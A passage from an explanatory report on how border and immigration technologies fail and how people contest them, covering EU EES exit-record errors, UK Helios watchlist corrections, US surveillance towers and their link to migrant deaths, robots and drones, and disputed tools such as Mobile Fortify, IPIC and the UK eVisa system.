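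The first reason is weak because a large airport handles far more people than a quiet road crossing, so 20 crossing points could account for a large share of travellers. Outsiders can't check the figure, because Frontex, the EU's border agency, told Boland that it doesn't collect waiting times for non-EU travellers, and the Commission doesn't publish which airports are worst affected. The travel industry was still calling the waits "unacceptable" in December (Cudahy, 2026, *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*). The Commission's second reason was much better, and complaints from travellers later supported it.

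### How a missing exit becomes an overstay

If officers register a traveller in the EES on arrival but only stamp her passport when she leaves, the system records an entry but no exit. Jane Nolan and her husband had this problem after spending 40 days in France, according to a Guardian report relayed in UA.News' *Jojo Moyes faces possible EU entry ban over EES error*. When they left in June, French authorities had suspended the EES to avoid queues, so officers stamped their passports. The couple later found that the EES showed no days left, when they should have had at least 50.

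Switching off the EES therefore shortened the queue but left travellers wrongly recorded as overstayers. Pausing only the fingerprints and photographs should do less damage if officers still scan each passport and record the exit.

In October, officers at Marseille airport accused the novelist Jojo Moyes of exceeding her 90 days. She had spent 23 days in the Schengen area in the previous six months, but the EES had not correctly recorded her departure from Portugal in May. Kosmo's *EU-Grenzsystem zählt Urlaubstage falsch*, which relays an investigation by Which?, says that an officer warned her of a €10,000 fine and a two-year ban if she returned before correcting the record. Unlike the Nolans, Moyes had no passport stamps to prove when she left, because the EES had replaced them. Portuguese authorities asked her for a certified copy of her passport and more evidence of her departure.

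A traveller in this position gets no separate notice and may discover the mistake only at the next border crossing, according to MixNews' *Неожиданная ошибка на границе ЕС грозит путешественникам штрафами до 10 000 евро* (2026). The Dutch border police, the Marechaussee, acknowledge in *Incorrect or missing registration in the Entry/Exit System (EES)* that exit records can be missing and that one person can have two files. The EU's online calculator may then also give the wrong answer. People have a right to have their data corrected, but a decision can take 45 days, and the police warn that even then they may not be able to change the data immediately.

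Since 11 August the UK government has advised travellers to carry proof of their last departure, according to Travelling for Business' *EES 90-day limit errors leave business travellers proving EU exits*. The advice is sensible, but it makes travellers responsible for records that the EES was supposed to keep.

The confirmed harm so far is mostly delay, worry and paperwork. When Kosmo reported Moyes's case, neither the fine nor the ban had taken effect. Another traveller told Which? that officers had held him for about two hours at the Serbia-Romania border because the EES lacked his earlier entry through the Channel Tunnel. One report, The Spanish Eye's *Brit wrongly banned from the EU due to Entry Exit System glitch* (2026), describes more serious harm from an error in Portugal.

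The number of people affected is unknown. The consumer organisation Which? heard from dozens of readers, while Euronews warned on the web page for *Incorrectly flagged as overstaying in Europe?* (2026) that errors could affect thousands. Both could be right, since most people whose exit records are missing may not have travelled again yet. But the readers who contacted Which? aren't a random sample, so their complaints show that the fault recurs but not how often.

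### ETIAS and the cost of a wrong record

These errors will matter more when the EU launches ETIAS, a travel authorisation that visa-exempt visitors will need before their trip. Under the ETIAS Regulation, software will check each application against EU and Interpol databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If it finds no possible match, it will approve the application without involving an official. If it finds one, staff at a central unit will check whether the match concerns the applicant. If it does, the case will go to a national office, which is the only body that can refuse an application.

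Most ETIAS applicants should get an answer within minutes, but others may wait four, 14 or 30 days, according to Price (2026), in *Travelers Get a Reprieve as Europe Pushes Back Its ETIAS Entry Requirement*. The software will check for overstays recorded in the EES, among other things, so a missing exit record could turn a wait of minutes into one of weeks. The manual review can correct the mistake only if the reviewer looks at evidence from outside the EES. Otherwise the reviewer will only confirm that the software read the record correctly.

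Wahl reported in April that ETIAS would start at the end of 2026. By 12 August the EU had postponed it indefinitely, according to Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026). Corry (2026) reports in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* that in mid-October ETIAS still had no launch date and its application website had not opened. ETIAS therefore has no operating figures on how many applications need manual review or how often reviewers overrule the software.

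### Helios and the errors officers couldn't correct

UK border officers sometimes knew a record was wrong but had no effective way to get it corrected. Since 2 October 2024, Border Force has used a system called Helios to search watchlists kept in separate databases. The software finds the record, and an officer decides whether to hold the traveller for more checks.

In November 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reprimanded the Home Office over Helios. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, a dedicated team had corrected mistakes in the old system in real time. In Helios, only the owner of the original data could correct them, and the Home Office had set up no proper way to report mistakes to the owner. It had also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which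 made it almost impossible to identify the record that needed correcting.

Between 2 and 11 October 2024, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. The Home Office introduced a temporary online form on 25 October 2025, almost 13 months after Helios went live. By March 2026 officers had used it to make more than 6,500 reports, and the department had removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

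That is about 40 reports a day, compared with about nine a day in October 2024. Some of the increase probably came from a backlog, and some staff in 2024 may not have known how to report a mistake. A manager who saw only the earlier number could easily have concluded that the data were fairly accurate.

The ICO found that the Home Office had broken the law on data accuracy, and the 5,000 removals are strong evidence that many records were wrong. The effect on travellers is less clear. The ICO said in its summary that inaccurate data "led to people being wrongly detained for additional border checks", but in the rest of its statement it mentioned only the potential for wrongful detention or refusal. It did not say how many people were detained or describe any individual case. Officers probably discovered many of the errors while dealing with a traveller, so some delays seem likely, but their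 number and length are unknown.

The Home Office's fix is temporary. Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors* describes a form on which officers identify each case by a reference number, so that other staff can investigate and correct or delete the data. The ICO wants the permanent replacement to correct mistakes "without delay", which matters because a traveller may be waiting while the officer fills in the form.

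### Passport gates and errors that nobody reports

The UK borders inspectorate sent people to watch officers at work, so it found problems that don't appear in administrative figures, including the overlong stints at the monitoring screens at Luton and Stansted and the outdated settled-status records. A count of passengers processed is the same whether or not officers watch the screens. But a short visit can't show how many impostors the gates admit, and officers may watch more carefully when an inspector is in the room.

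| Official figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Over 160 million EES entries and exits | Crossings that the system recorded | Crossings that it missed or attached to the wrong person |
| Over 50,000 EES refusals | Decisions to refuse entry | How many of those decisions were wrong |
| About 20 EES crossing points in difficulty | Places | How many travellers waited, and for how long |
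| Over 6,500 Helios reports | Mistakes that officers noticed and reported | Mistakes that nobody noticed, and the harm to travellers |

Official figures may eventually include some people wrongly accused of overstaying, since they have a reason to complain once they find out, but an impostor whom a gate has admitted has every reason to keep quiet. If Border Force catches ten impostors at its gates in a month, no one can tell from that figure alone whether ten people tried or a hundred.

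## Towers, drones and robots: audits and field studies

Someone who walks across open desert may leave no record of the crossing, unlike an impostor who passes a gate. Agencies therefore use towers, drones and robots to look for people whom no official has seen.

### How a tower finds someone

Suppose a man walks north into Arizona at night. Radar on a surveillance tower detects movement, and software turns a camera towards it. A model classifies the shape as a person, an animal or a vehicle. The tower then tracks the man and alerts a Border Patrol agent. None of these steps requires human action. The agent looks at the picture and decides whether to send a patrol. No rule sets a deadline for that decision, but a man walking at four kilometres an hour covers a kilometre every 15 minutes.

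Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told The Markup that for more than 20 years ground sensors were supposed to turn cameras towards a disturbance, but the technology never seemed to work. The defence company Anduril then introduced towers whose software points the camera and identifies what is in view.

Some newer towers also send less video to human monitors. According to Washington Technology, GDIT's tower recognises objects on site, so it doesn't have to transmit full-quality video. This suits remote places with slow connections. But if the model mistakes a crouching person for a cow, the agent may get neither an alert nor the footage that would reveal the mistake. An agency could measure such misses by sending its own staff past a tower without telling the operators when, and counting the alerts.

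### More towers, few published results

In its *DHS Annual Assessment* (June 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives two figures for the number of towers in the field, 803 and 830. DHS plans to have about 2,300 by March 2034. Officials said that this would include 1,497 new long-range autonomous towers along coasts and waterways, which brings the total to 2,300 only if the current number is 803. They expect about $1 billion from the 2025 budget law for new towers and upgrades.

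Since DHS created the programme in 2022, it has had no approved baseline of cost, schedule and performance goals for auditors to judge it against. Officials blamed changes in funding and instructions to buy more autonomous towers, and said they expected approval by January 2026. The older towers have met the three main requirements, for detection, availability and data transmission, but testing for future deployments had not begun when GAO reviewed the programme. GAO's assessment gives no rate of missed people or false alerts.

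Those rates will matter more as the network grows. If each of 2,300 towers sent ten alerts a day and an agent spent a minute on each, checking them would take about 48 eight-hour shifts a day. This estimate doesn't account for limits on how many machines one person can supervise. EFF (2026), which opposes the expansion, objects that the towers also monitor towns, school playgrounds and residents' backyards.

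### Empty posts and cameras out of service

Most cameras on the US–Canada border still need someone to watch them. GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (February 2026) found only three autonomous towers there as of September 2024. Between 2019 and 2024, Border Patrol added 28 camera towers and 1,450 ground sensors along that border. The specialists who monitor this equipment also answer agents' radio calls and write intelligence reports, and only 88 of their 115 posts were filled.

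The shortage was worst in the Swanton sector, which covers Vermont and parts of New York and New Hampshire. The sector made 79% of the northern border's apprehensions in fiscal 2024 but had filled only 57% of its specialist posts. Officials from three sectors said that specialists leave for better-paid government jobs. The official in charge of workforce planning told GAO that Border Patrol had no plans to improve recruitment or retention. DHS has since accepted GAO's recommendation to write a plan for doing so.

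Equipment was also often unavailable. In the Detroit sector, the cameras on one type of tower were available about 90% of the time in fiscal 2021 but 76% in 2024, equivalent to an average camera being out of service for 88 days a year. Officials said the cameras had reached the end of their lives and that problems with the manufacturer had delayed the replacements, which they have since installed.

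Poor communications can keep a working sensor from bringing help. Of 49 northern stations, 28 reported problems with agents' field radios, and seven of the eight sectors said that poor mobile coverage limited or delayed pictures from remote sensors. In winter, frozen ground prevents staff from moving some buried sensors or changing their batteries.

The southern border has had similar problems. Ageing equipment and changing priorities held back surveillance projects between 2014 and early 2020, according to a report by the department's inspector general summarised in Defense Daily's *Shifting Priorities, Outdated Systems Hamper Border Security Tech Deployments and Use*. Officials told GAO that spare parts and new equipment have made towers there more reliable since February 2025.

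It is also unclear what the equipment achieves when it works. GAO recommended in 2019 that Border Patrol measure its effectiveness on the northern border, and by May 2025 the agency had written objectives meant to lead to such measures. In 2017 GAO found that agents had credited some apprehensions and seizures to the wrong technology. A statistic such as "arrests assisted by towers" is therefore weak evidence unless someone has checked the entries.

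### Fewer apprehensions near the towers

*Modeling the Impact of Border-Enforcement Measures* (Treyger, Robbins and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study paid for by DHS, is the best available study and avoids those entries by comparing places with and without towers. Border Patrol divides the southern border into roughly 700 zones. The study left out zones without apprehensions and followed the other 573 over 76 months, up to March 2019. It counted a zone as covered if a tower could survey at least 30% of it.

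The first method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time. Suppose apprehensions fall from 100 a month to 60 in a zone with a new tower, and from 100 to 80 in zones without one. The method assumes that apprehensions in the first zone would also have fallen to 80 without the tower, so the estimated effect of the tower is a 25% reduction. The second method, synthetic control, compares the tower zones with a weighted mix of other zones that had a similar history.

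The researchers found about 27% fewer apprehensions where integrated fixed towers stood, with a likely range of 18% to 34%. The estimate rose to 49% in a simpler model that assumed the same trend along the whole border, and fell to just over 20% when they compared zones only within the Tucson sector. Synthetic control also pointed to a reduction, but it was statistically clear for only the first and last of the five groups of towers.

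A fall in apprehensions can mean two different things, because

**apprehensions = people who cross × share whom agents catch**

Apprehensions fell in zones with towers. Treyger and colleagues conclude that the towers deterred people from crossing there, since better detection alone would have raised the number. For example, if 100 people cross a zone and agents catch half, they make 50 apprehensions. If a new tower raises the share to 60% but leads 40 people to cross elsewhere, agents make only 36. The researchers accept that Border Patrol may also have moved agents away from zones with towers. Cameras on tethered balloons seemed to raise apprehensions by more than 20%, though the evidence for this was weaker.

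People deterred from crossing in one zone may cross in another. A practitioner's reply in HSToday argues that apprehensions often fall for this reason. If people move into the comparison zones, apprehensions rise there, which could make the towers' effect look larger than it is. On the study's web page, Treyger and colleagues recommend examining the unwatched routes around each tower, which would help show whether crossings have moved.

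A zone can have fewer apprehensions simply because fewer people enter it, so Washington Technology misreads the study when it describes it as finding that towers hindered agents from apprehending people. The study covers older towers, whose feeds people watched, so it doesn't show how well autonomous ones work. Robbins, Treyger and Chang (2025) report the same main finding in a journal article, *Quasi-Experimental Evaluations of Border-Enforcement Measures*, but it is a later version of the same research and not independent confirmation.

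### Longer routes, deaths and rescues

If people go around the towers, they may die on the alternative route. Nearly 4,000 people are known to have died trying to cross southern Arizona between 1990 and about 2022. Where the cause of death was established, it was mostly exposure.

In *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary "Funnel Effect" on the U.S.-Mexico Border* (2019), the geographer Samuel Chambers and colleagues tested whether surveillance towers were linked to migrant deaths. They modelled the energy a person needs to cross each part of a busy Arizona corridor, then compared the results with the locations of surveillance equipment and human remains. The locations of the equipment, the routes and the remains were significantly correlated. Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier* reports Chambers's calculation that routes around the cameras often require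 more water than a person can carry. A 2025 study in *Political Geography* found that avoiding the watched zones doubled people's water loss, according to Washington Technology.

Other research supports parts of this explanation without testing towers. According to the University of Idaho, a model of water loss in the Sonoran Desert showed that the physical strain of the crossing is enough to cause fatal dehydration and can explain where people die. *Climate impact or policy choice?* disputes the official view that hotter weather is causing the rise in deaths, noting that routes have moved to higher and shadier ground. *Manufacturing Desolation* (Boyce, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) traces how government policy made part of the Arizona desert remote.

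The evidence that towers lengthen routes is fairly good, but the number of deaths they cause is unknown. Walls, patrols and smugglers also change routes, and people find remains only where they search. Several of these studies come from the same small group of researchers, so a test by other researchers would be valuable.

US Customs and Border Protection, the agency that includes Border Patrol, rejects the charge. Asked about it by The American Prospect, a spokesperson said that preventing deaths is central to the agency's mission. Towers can help agents find someone who is injured or dehydrated, and a policy analyst told The Markup that some people might walk up to a tower to be picked up. But a tower may save people within its view and still endanger those who go around it. A count of rescues can't show which effect is larger, because rescues also rise when more people get into danger.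 Researchers would need to compare deaths inside and outside each tower's view, before and after it was installed. They would also need better records, because GAO's *Southwest Border* (2022) found that Border Patrol had not collected complete data on deaths.

### The Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023

In 2021 Israel completed a barrier around Gaza that included a steel fence, underground sensors, radar, cameras and remotely operated machine guns. Soldiers in control rooms watched the screens and fired the guns themselves. On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies broke through the barrier in dozens of places, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

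The system detected the attack, and soldiers at the Nahal Oz base reported seeing people running towards the fence. But drones dropped explosives on cameras, communications equipment and the remote guns, while gunmen shot out other cameras. The operators lost much of their view within minutes, and attackers then overran the base. According to the Israeli army's inquiry into the battle, 53 soldiers died there, including many of the women who had been watching the screens.

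The army published its main findings in February 2025. An outside panel led by retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's inquiries that November and judged some of them inadequate. The army's findings and the panel's review both describe failures that began long before the attacks on the cameras.

| Failure | What went wrong | Would better sensors have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Attackers disabled cameras, communications and remote guns together | Yes, if they had independent backups |
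| Staffing | The army had 767 soldiers on the border, against more than 1,000 attackers in the first half hour | Only by giving the soldiers more warning |
| Intelligence | The army had obtained a Hamas attack plan but believed that Hamas was deterred and couldn't carry it out | No |
| Command | Officers discussed warning signs during the night but didn't put the border on full alert | No |

The disabled cameras made the disaster worse, but so few soldiers were there to respond because commanders had relied on the barrier and expected, at worst, small raids at a few points. Women who watched the screens had also reported for months that Hamas was rehearsing attacks. These findings come from military inquiries, so they leave open how much blame belongs to the politicians who set the policy towards Hamas.

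The most useful technical lesson for other borders is that the system should raise an alarm when many cameras fail within minutes of one another, and send it over a separate link to people outside the area. A single camera failure is usually a maintenance problem. The alarm would still achieve little if nobody was close enough to respond.

### Robots on patrol

There is much less evidence on robots than on towers. In November 2025 the Chinese company UBTech announced a contract worth 264 million yuan (about $37 million) to supply its Walker S2 humanoid robots to a centre in Fangchenggang, near the border with Vietnam. Their planned work included guiding travellers, patrolling and inspecting industrial sites. The announcement gave no figures on how often the robots fall, how many travellers they help or how often staff take over. The American company Foundation has pitched its Phantom humanoid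 for border patrol, but as of August 2026 it had no US contract for that work.

In February 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) described trials in Virginia and Texas of a 45-kilogram four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics. The robot carried cameras and other sensors over rough ground. A handler either steered it or set its route in advance, and agents would decide what to do about anything it found. DHS's account focused on what the robot could do, so it is weak evidence of how often the robot would fail on a real patrol.

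A robot dog proved useful in a Massachusetts police operation in March 2024. State police sent the remotely controlled machine into a house where a man had barricaded himself. He knocked it over, but it righted itself and followed him upstairs, and he then shot it three times. The police lost contact with the robot, but no officer had been in the line of fire. The lost connection did little harm because nobody else was inside, but a similar failure on a desert patrol could leave an injured person without help.

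Wheeled robots from the American company Knightscope have operated in public places for longer, and their mishaps are better documented. In 2016 one collided with a toddler at a Californian shopping centre. His parents said it knocked him down and ran over his foot, while the company said the robot had swerved and the boy had run into it. Another fell into a fountain in Washington, DC, in 2017. The robots were slow and the known injuries were minor, but even a minor injury could lead to a product liability claim.

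The robot's worst documented failure was an emergency call that didn't reach the police. NBC News's *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) describes a woman in Huntington Park, California, who saw a fight and pressed the emergency button on a police-branded Knightscope robot. It told her to step out of the way and continued its patrol. The police chief said the button wasn't yet connected to his department, so calls went to the company. Someone else called 911, but a police-branded robot that can't contact the police can be worse than no robot if it delays that call.

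A robot may also be less autonomous than it seems. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests, but it later emerged that people had controlled much of this remotely. Remote control can be a sensible safeguard, but a buyer who mistakes it for autonomy will underestimate how many staff the robot needs and how much a lost connection would affect it. New York police tested a Knightscope robot in the Times Square subway station from September 2023 and ended the trial within months. An officer had to accompany the robot, so it saved little labour.

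### Drones that answer emergency calls

The evidence for emergency drones is better, because they do a narrow job with a measurable result. Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues (2023) tested drones carrying defibrillators in western Sweden (*Drone delivery of automated external defibrillators compared with ambulance arrival in real-life suspected out-of-hospital cardiac arrests*). When a dispatcher suspected a cardiac arrest, an alert went to a drone pilot as well as an ambulance. The pilot got air traffic clearance and supervised the flight, while the drone flew itself and lowered the defibrillator on a winch.

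During the study, the area had 211 suspected cardiac arrests. Drones took off for 72 of them and delivered 58 defibrillators. In the 55 cases where the researchers could compare arrival times, the drone arrived before the ambulance 37 times, by a median of just over three minutes. Only 18 of those 37 patients had actually had a cardiac arrest, and bystanders attached the defibrillator to six of them. Two of the six received a shock, and one of those two survived for at least 30 days.

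Three minutes is a large gain for someone whose heart has stopped, but one survivor isn't enough to show that drones improve survival overall. The main difficulty was that someone had to leave the patient, fetch the defibrillator and use it. A caller who is alone may have to interrupt chest compressions to do this. Faster drones wouldn't solve that problem, but guidance from a dispatcher might.

Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018, often before a patrol car arrives. Mehrotra and Marx (2024), in WIRED's *The Age of the Drone Police Is Here*, analysed nearly 10,000 of these flights and found that about one in ten had no clearly stated purpose and that drones spent more time over poorer neighbourhoods. Officers in Chula Vista decide which calls get a drone. Suppliers now sell drones in rooftop docks that can take off automatically when a call or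 a gunshot sensor triggers them, usually with a remote pilot still responsible for the flight. A false gunshot alert would then put a camera over someone's home before the pilot had checked whether there was a reason to send it.

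## Complaints and court cases: what happens when people contest a result

A resident can see a police drone above her garden, but people singled out by immigration software often don't know the software exists, so they can't tell whether it made a mistake. Their chances of getting a mistake corrected depend on whether they find out about the software, can see the reasons for the result and can correct the data, and on who reviews the result and how long the review takes.

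### The visa tool withdrawn before a ruling

From 2015 the UK Home Office ran software that rated visa applications red, amber or green, partly by the applicant's nationality. Officers still made each decision but examined red applications more closely. The department didn't tell applicants their rating and kept its list of suspect nationalities secret.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the legal campaign group Foxglove took the Home Office to court. They argued that the tool discriminated by race and reinforced its own results. If officers check applicants from one country more closely and so refuse more of them, those refusals count as evidence that the country is risky, and next year's applicants from there are more likely to get a red rating.

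The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a judge had ruled, and promised to redesign it, but didn't accept the allegations. The withdrawal helped later applicants, but people it had already refused got no judgment they could use to reopen their cases, and nobody established how many refusals the ratings had influenced.

### A tool that ranks people for enforcement

Another Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), applies department-written rules to the department's own records. It recommends which case an official should consider next and what action to consider. The official accepts or rejects the recommendation. The Home Office says that staff decide, that they have no targets for accepting or rejecting, and that nothing happens to the migrant until someone enters the action in a separate casework system.

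The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the training materials. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. An official with a backlog can therefore save time by agreeing with the software. This is a good reason to suspect rubber-stamping, but it doesn't show that it happens. Acceptance rates for each type of action would be better evidence, especially if officials also received some deliberately wrong recommendations.

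According to Privacy International, migrants don't learn that IPIC has processed their data. Outsiders have also struggled to find out what it does. One man asked the Home Office about it in October 2023 under freedom of information law. The department refused to release the training materials and took until March 2024 to review that refusal. He complained to the ICO, the data protection regulator, which had to issue a formal notice to get a response from the department. The Home Office released more material in October 2024, and the ICO let it withhold the rest in November, almost 13 months after the request.

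The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) concerns whether the Home Office could keep parts of some documents secret. It accepts the department's explanation that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool" and involves no profiling. The ICO read the documents but didn't test how officials use the tool's recommendations. It also set aside most of the man's data protection arguments because they weren't directly relevant to secrecy. The notice is therefore weak evidence that the human review is meaningful.

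The Home Office argued that migrants could use the hidden details to make their cases look unimportant. The man replied that knowing what a tool recommends doesn't reveal how it reaches a recommendation, and that migrants would also need to control the facts it relies on. He seems right about a plain list of the actions IPIC can recommend. The department's argument is more convincing for the exact criteria, since someone who knew them could sometimes change an address or delay an application.

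The two sides also disagree about what IPIC is for. Privacy International found references in the training materials to bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme. The Home Office says that IPIC never recommends granting or refusing anything and only suggests which case needs attention. Both could be true, because a suggestion to consider someone for removal can lead an official to open their file much sooner without recommending that they be removed.

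In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a tool used for reviewing electronic tags. According to Privacy International (2025), migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review, and they can't challenge processing that nobody has told them about. The ICO doesn't appear to have published a decision. Privacy International's previous complaint, in August 2022, was about GPS ankle tags for up to 600 migrants. The ICO announced an enforcement notice in March 2024 because the Home Office hadn't properly assessed the privacy risks (ICO, 2024). At the same pace, a decision on IPIC would come in about March 2027. A successful complaint may also achieve less than it seems to, because the Home Office can still use the location data it collected unlawfully, according to Privacy International's *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement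 Notice on GPS Tagging*.

### One woman and two wrong names

US agencies use Mobile Fortify, a face-search app, for immigration enforcement away from the border, although their staff include border officers. An agent photographs someone's face with a phone. The app sends the picture to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose software searches government records and returns possible matches with names and other details. The agent then decides whether to detain the person, perhaps within moments and on a public street.

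During an immigration raid in Woodburn, Oregon, in October 2025, ICE's facial recognition app gave two different names for one detained woman, and both were wrong. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* bases this on a CBP official's testimony. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1353* (2026) lists just one news report of the mistake. The testimony is fairly good evidence, since an official has little reason to invent an error by the agency's own app, but it can't show how common such errors are.

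The second scan was useful only because it returned a different name from the first. If the app had returned the same wrong name twice, the agents could easily have taken that as confirmation, even though both scans compared the same face with the same records. A fingerprint or a genuine document would have been a much better check.

According to 404 Media, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has told lawmakers that a result from the app is a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. But in a statement reported in La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes*, DHS says that results are advisory and are neither the sole nor the main basis for enforcement. La Nación's *El ICE y las nuevas formas de rastrear migrantes* also reports that officers may accept, reject or question a result.

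The two positions would lead to opposite outcomes for a citizen whom the app mistakes for a foreigner. Her birth certificate doesn't help her if the app's match is definitive, but the officer has to weigh the certificate against the match if it is only advisory. Records of what officers did when the app and a document disagreed would show which rule they follow, but DHS hasn't published any.

The government also argues that the app protects people. Officials quoted in The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology* said that officers had used it more than 100,000 times and had detained fewer people with legal status as a result. This is plausible because a correct match can clear someone who has left her papers at home. But the officials gave no figures for detentions before and after officers began using the app, and the number of uses doesn't show how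 many results were wrong.

According to *Mobile Fortify*, an advisory for immigrant communities, a person can't refuse the scan, and DHS keeps the new photograph and its location for 15 years whether or not the app finds a match. DHS therefore keeps a record even of a citizen who clears up a mistake on the spot.

Illinois and Chicago sued DHS over the app in January 2026. They also accuse the department of abandoning safeguards it adopted for face recognition in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. In February, the government told the court it would seek dismissal, partly for lack of jurisdiction (Mustafa, 2026, *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*). If the court dismisses the case, it won't examine how often the app is wrong.

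A court can help people without ruling on the software, as it did for the woman in Oregon. The official's testimony about the two wrong names came from her lawsuit. ICE had arrested her without a warrant on 30 October 2025 and moved her to Washington State. Her lawyers went to court the same day, and she was free within five days. The judge later ordered agents in Oregon to assess whether a person is likely to escape before arresting them without a warrant, and the government appealed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, describes a dispute about warrants and doesn't mention Mobile Fortify. Still, the order should protect other people whom the app misidentifies, because a match alone doesn't show that a person is likely to escape.

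Contesting a facial recognition match could become harder as local police start using ICE's app. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* describes a version for officers working under ICE's authority. It would search more than 250 million records and tell the officer either not to detain the person or to contact ICE with a reference code. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reported in June that some forces already had it.

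With the federal version, a woman who hears the wrong name can object that it isn't hers. A local officer who has only a code can't notice that the name, age or sex is wrong until ICE supplies more information. Searching more faces can also produce more false matches. By a rough rule, limiting false matches to one search in 1,000 among 250 million faces would require a false match rate of about one in 250 billion comparisons. Some algorithms avoid this problem, but the agencies would have to show that theirs does.

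### People who couldn't prove their right to stay

A faulty record can harm someone even when no official suspects them of anything. At the end of 2024 the Home Office replaced millions of people's immigration documents with eVisas, online records of their right to live in the UK. Employers and landlords can check a record but can't correct it. If it is wrong, the person has to ask the Home Office to fix it and may lose a job or a flat in the meantime.

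Two people challenged the department's policy of never issuing any other form of proof. Computer Weekly (2026) describes one as a refugee who had survived trafficking and the other as a vulnerable adult. One had been unable to prove their status for six months and the other for nine, because the system locked them out or showed incorrect information.

The claimants in *R (BSC and Suarez) v SSHD* (2026) lost in the Administrative Court in March 2026. According to the case summary, they first argued that the law gave the Home Office a choice between physical and electronic documents, so it couldn't rule out physical ones in every case. The judge held that the department had to consider whether to issue a document, but could choose to issue all of them electronically. The claimants also argued that a system with known faults and no backup was irrational. The judge found that reasonable people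 could disagree about the need for a backup, particularly as the Home Office was taking other steps to deal with errors.

The judge accepted that mistakes in eVisas cause "real hardship", including trouble with work, bank accounts, housing and free health care. The ruling therefore means that the policy is lawful, but it provides little evidence about whether the system is reliable. More than 81,000 genuine errors were reported between April and October 2025, according to Housing Rights Information's *More news items and new guides* (2026).

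People waiting for a decision on an extension have had a similar problem. They keep their existing rights while they wait, but the Home Office gave many of them no document to prove it, and some lost their jobs. The High Court found the failure to provide proof unlawful in June 2024, according to New Law Journal (2024). The government appealed, and Casemine's *Rationality, Digital Status and Section 3C Leave* interprets the Court of Appeal's ruling as finding no general duty to provide immediate digital proof.

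Complaints to the data protection regulator, the ICO, have also moved slowly. One man's account showed an expired student visa instead of his new spouse visa for almost half a year, and the ICO found that the Home Office had broken data protection law. But in November 2025, 19 organisations asked the ICO to investigate the whole eVisa system, and five months later it was still considering the request, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data watchdog accused of dragging feet on eVisa investigation* (2026).

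The ICO could not say how many complaints about eVisas it had received. To count them, it would have had to search about 425 Home Office cases by hand, at three or four minutes each. That would have taken 21 to 28 hours, which exceeded the legal cost limit for answering the question. But this is little work for finding out whether a system used by millions has a recurring fault.

### Canadian refusals and the Chinook spreadsheet

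Canada's Federal Court handles thousands of challenges to immigration decisions each year, and some concern Chinook, a tool that officers at the immigration department (IRCC) have used since 2018. It displays applicants' details in a spreadsheet so that officers can work through many files quickly, and it offers standard wording for refusal reasons. IRCC says that Chinook contains no AI and that an officer decides every case, though the department's own figures suggest that a decision often takes under two minutes.

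A refusal letter doesn't normally mention Chinook. Much of what outsiders know about the tool comes from an official's sworn statement in *Ocran v. Canada*, a study permit case that ran from 2019 to 2022. The department keeps the officer's final notes in its main system but not the working spreadsheet. A lawyer who suspects that an officer refused 50 applicants in a row with the same sentence can't check this from her client's file.

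In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian businessman argued that artificial intelligence had decided to refuse him a work permit. The judge rejected the challenge, saying that AI had assembled some of the input but an officer had made the decision. In the judge's view, the court had to ask whether the decision was reasonable in light of the record, whether or not the officer had used AI. The judge described Chinook as AI, which IRCC disputes, but under this approach the disagreement didn't affect the result.

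This approach helps applicants because they don't need to prove how any software works. A refusal is unreasonable if the notes ignore important evidence, whether the officer typed them or picked them from a menu. In *Patel v. Canada* (2020), a case whose outcome didn't depend on Chinook, the court set aside a study permit refusal. It accepted that visa offices are under great pressure but held that their decisions must still respond to the facts of the case.

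However, reviewing the reasons for one refusal can't reveal a fault that affects applicants as a group. Suppose a sorting tool marks 1,000 applicants from one country as complex, and 200 applicants with similar files from another. Officers look harder at the first group and find real weaknesses in many of their files. Each refusal may be reasonable on its own, even though applicants from the first country get worse treatment. Only a comparison across files would show this, and an individual applicant doesn't have the other files.

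Winning in court may not help an applicant much. The court normally sends the application to another officer, who can refuse it again for better reasons. By then, a student may have missed the start of her course.

### What gets in the way

The table compares the cases. For eVisas and Canadian refusals, it describes the usual position, and individual cases vary.

| Case | Did the person know? | Could they see the reasons? | Could they correct the data? | Who reviewed the result? | How long did it take? |
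|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa streaming | Not usually | The refusal, but not the colour rating | Not the rating | An officer in each case; no court ruled on the tool | About five years until withdrawal |
| IPIC | Usually not | No | Only by asking for their own records first | An official who sees the recommendation | 13 months for partial information |
| Mobile Fortify in Oregon | She may have seen the phone | Not known | Not known | Agents using the same app; a judge considered the arrest | Free within five days; about three months until the press reported the error |
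| eVisas | Yes | Often only the faulty record | Yes, through the Home Office | The Home Office; a judge reviewed the policy | Six and nine months for the two claimants |
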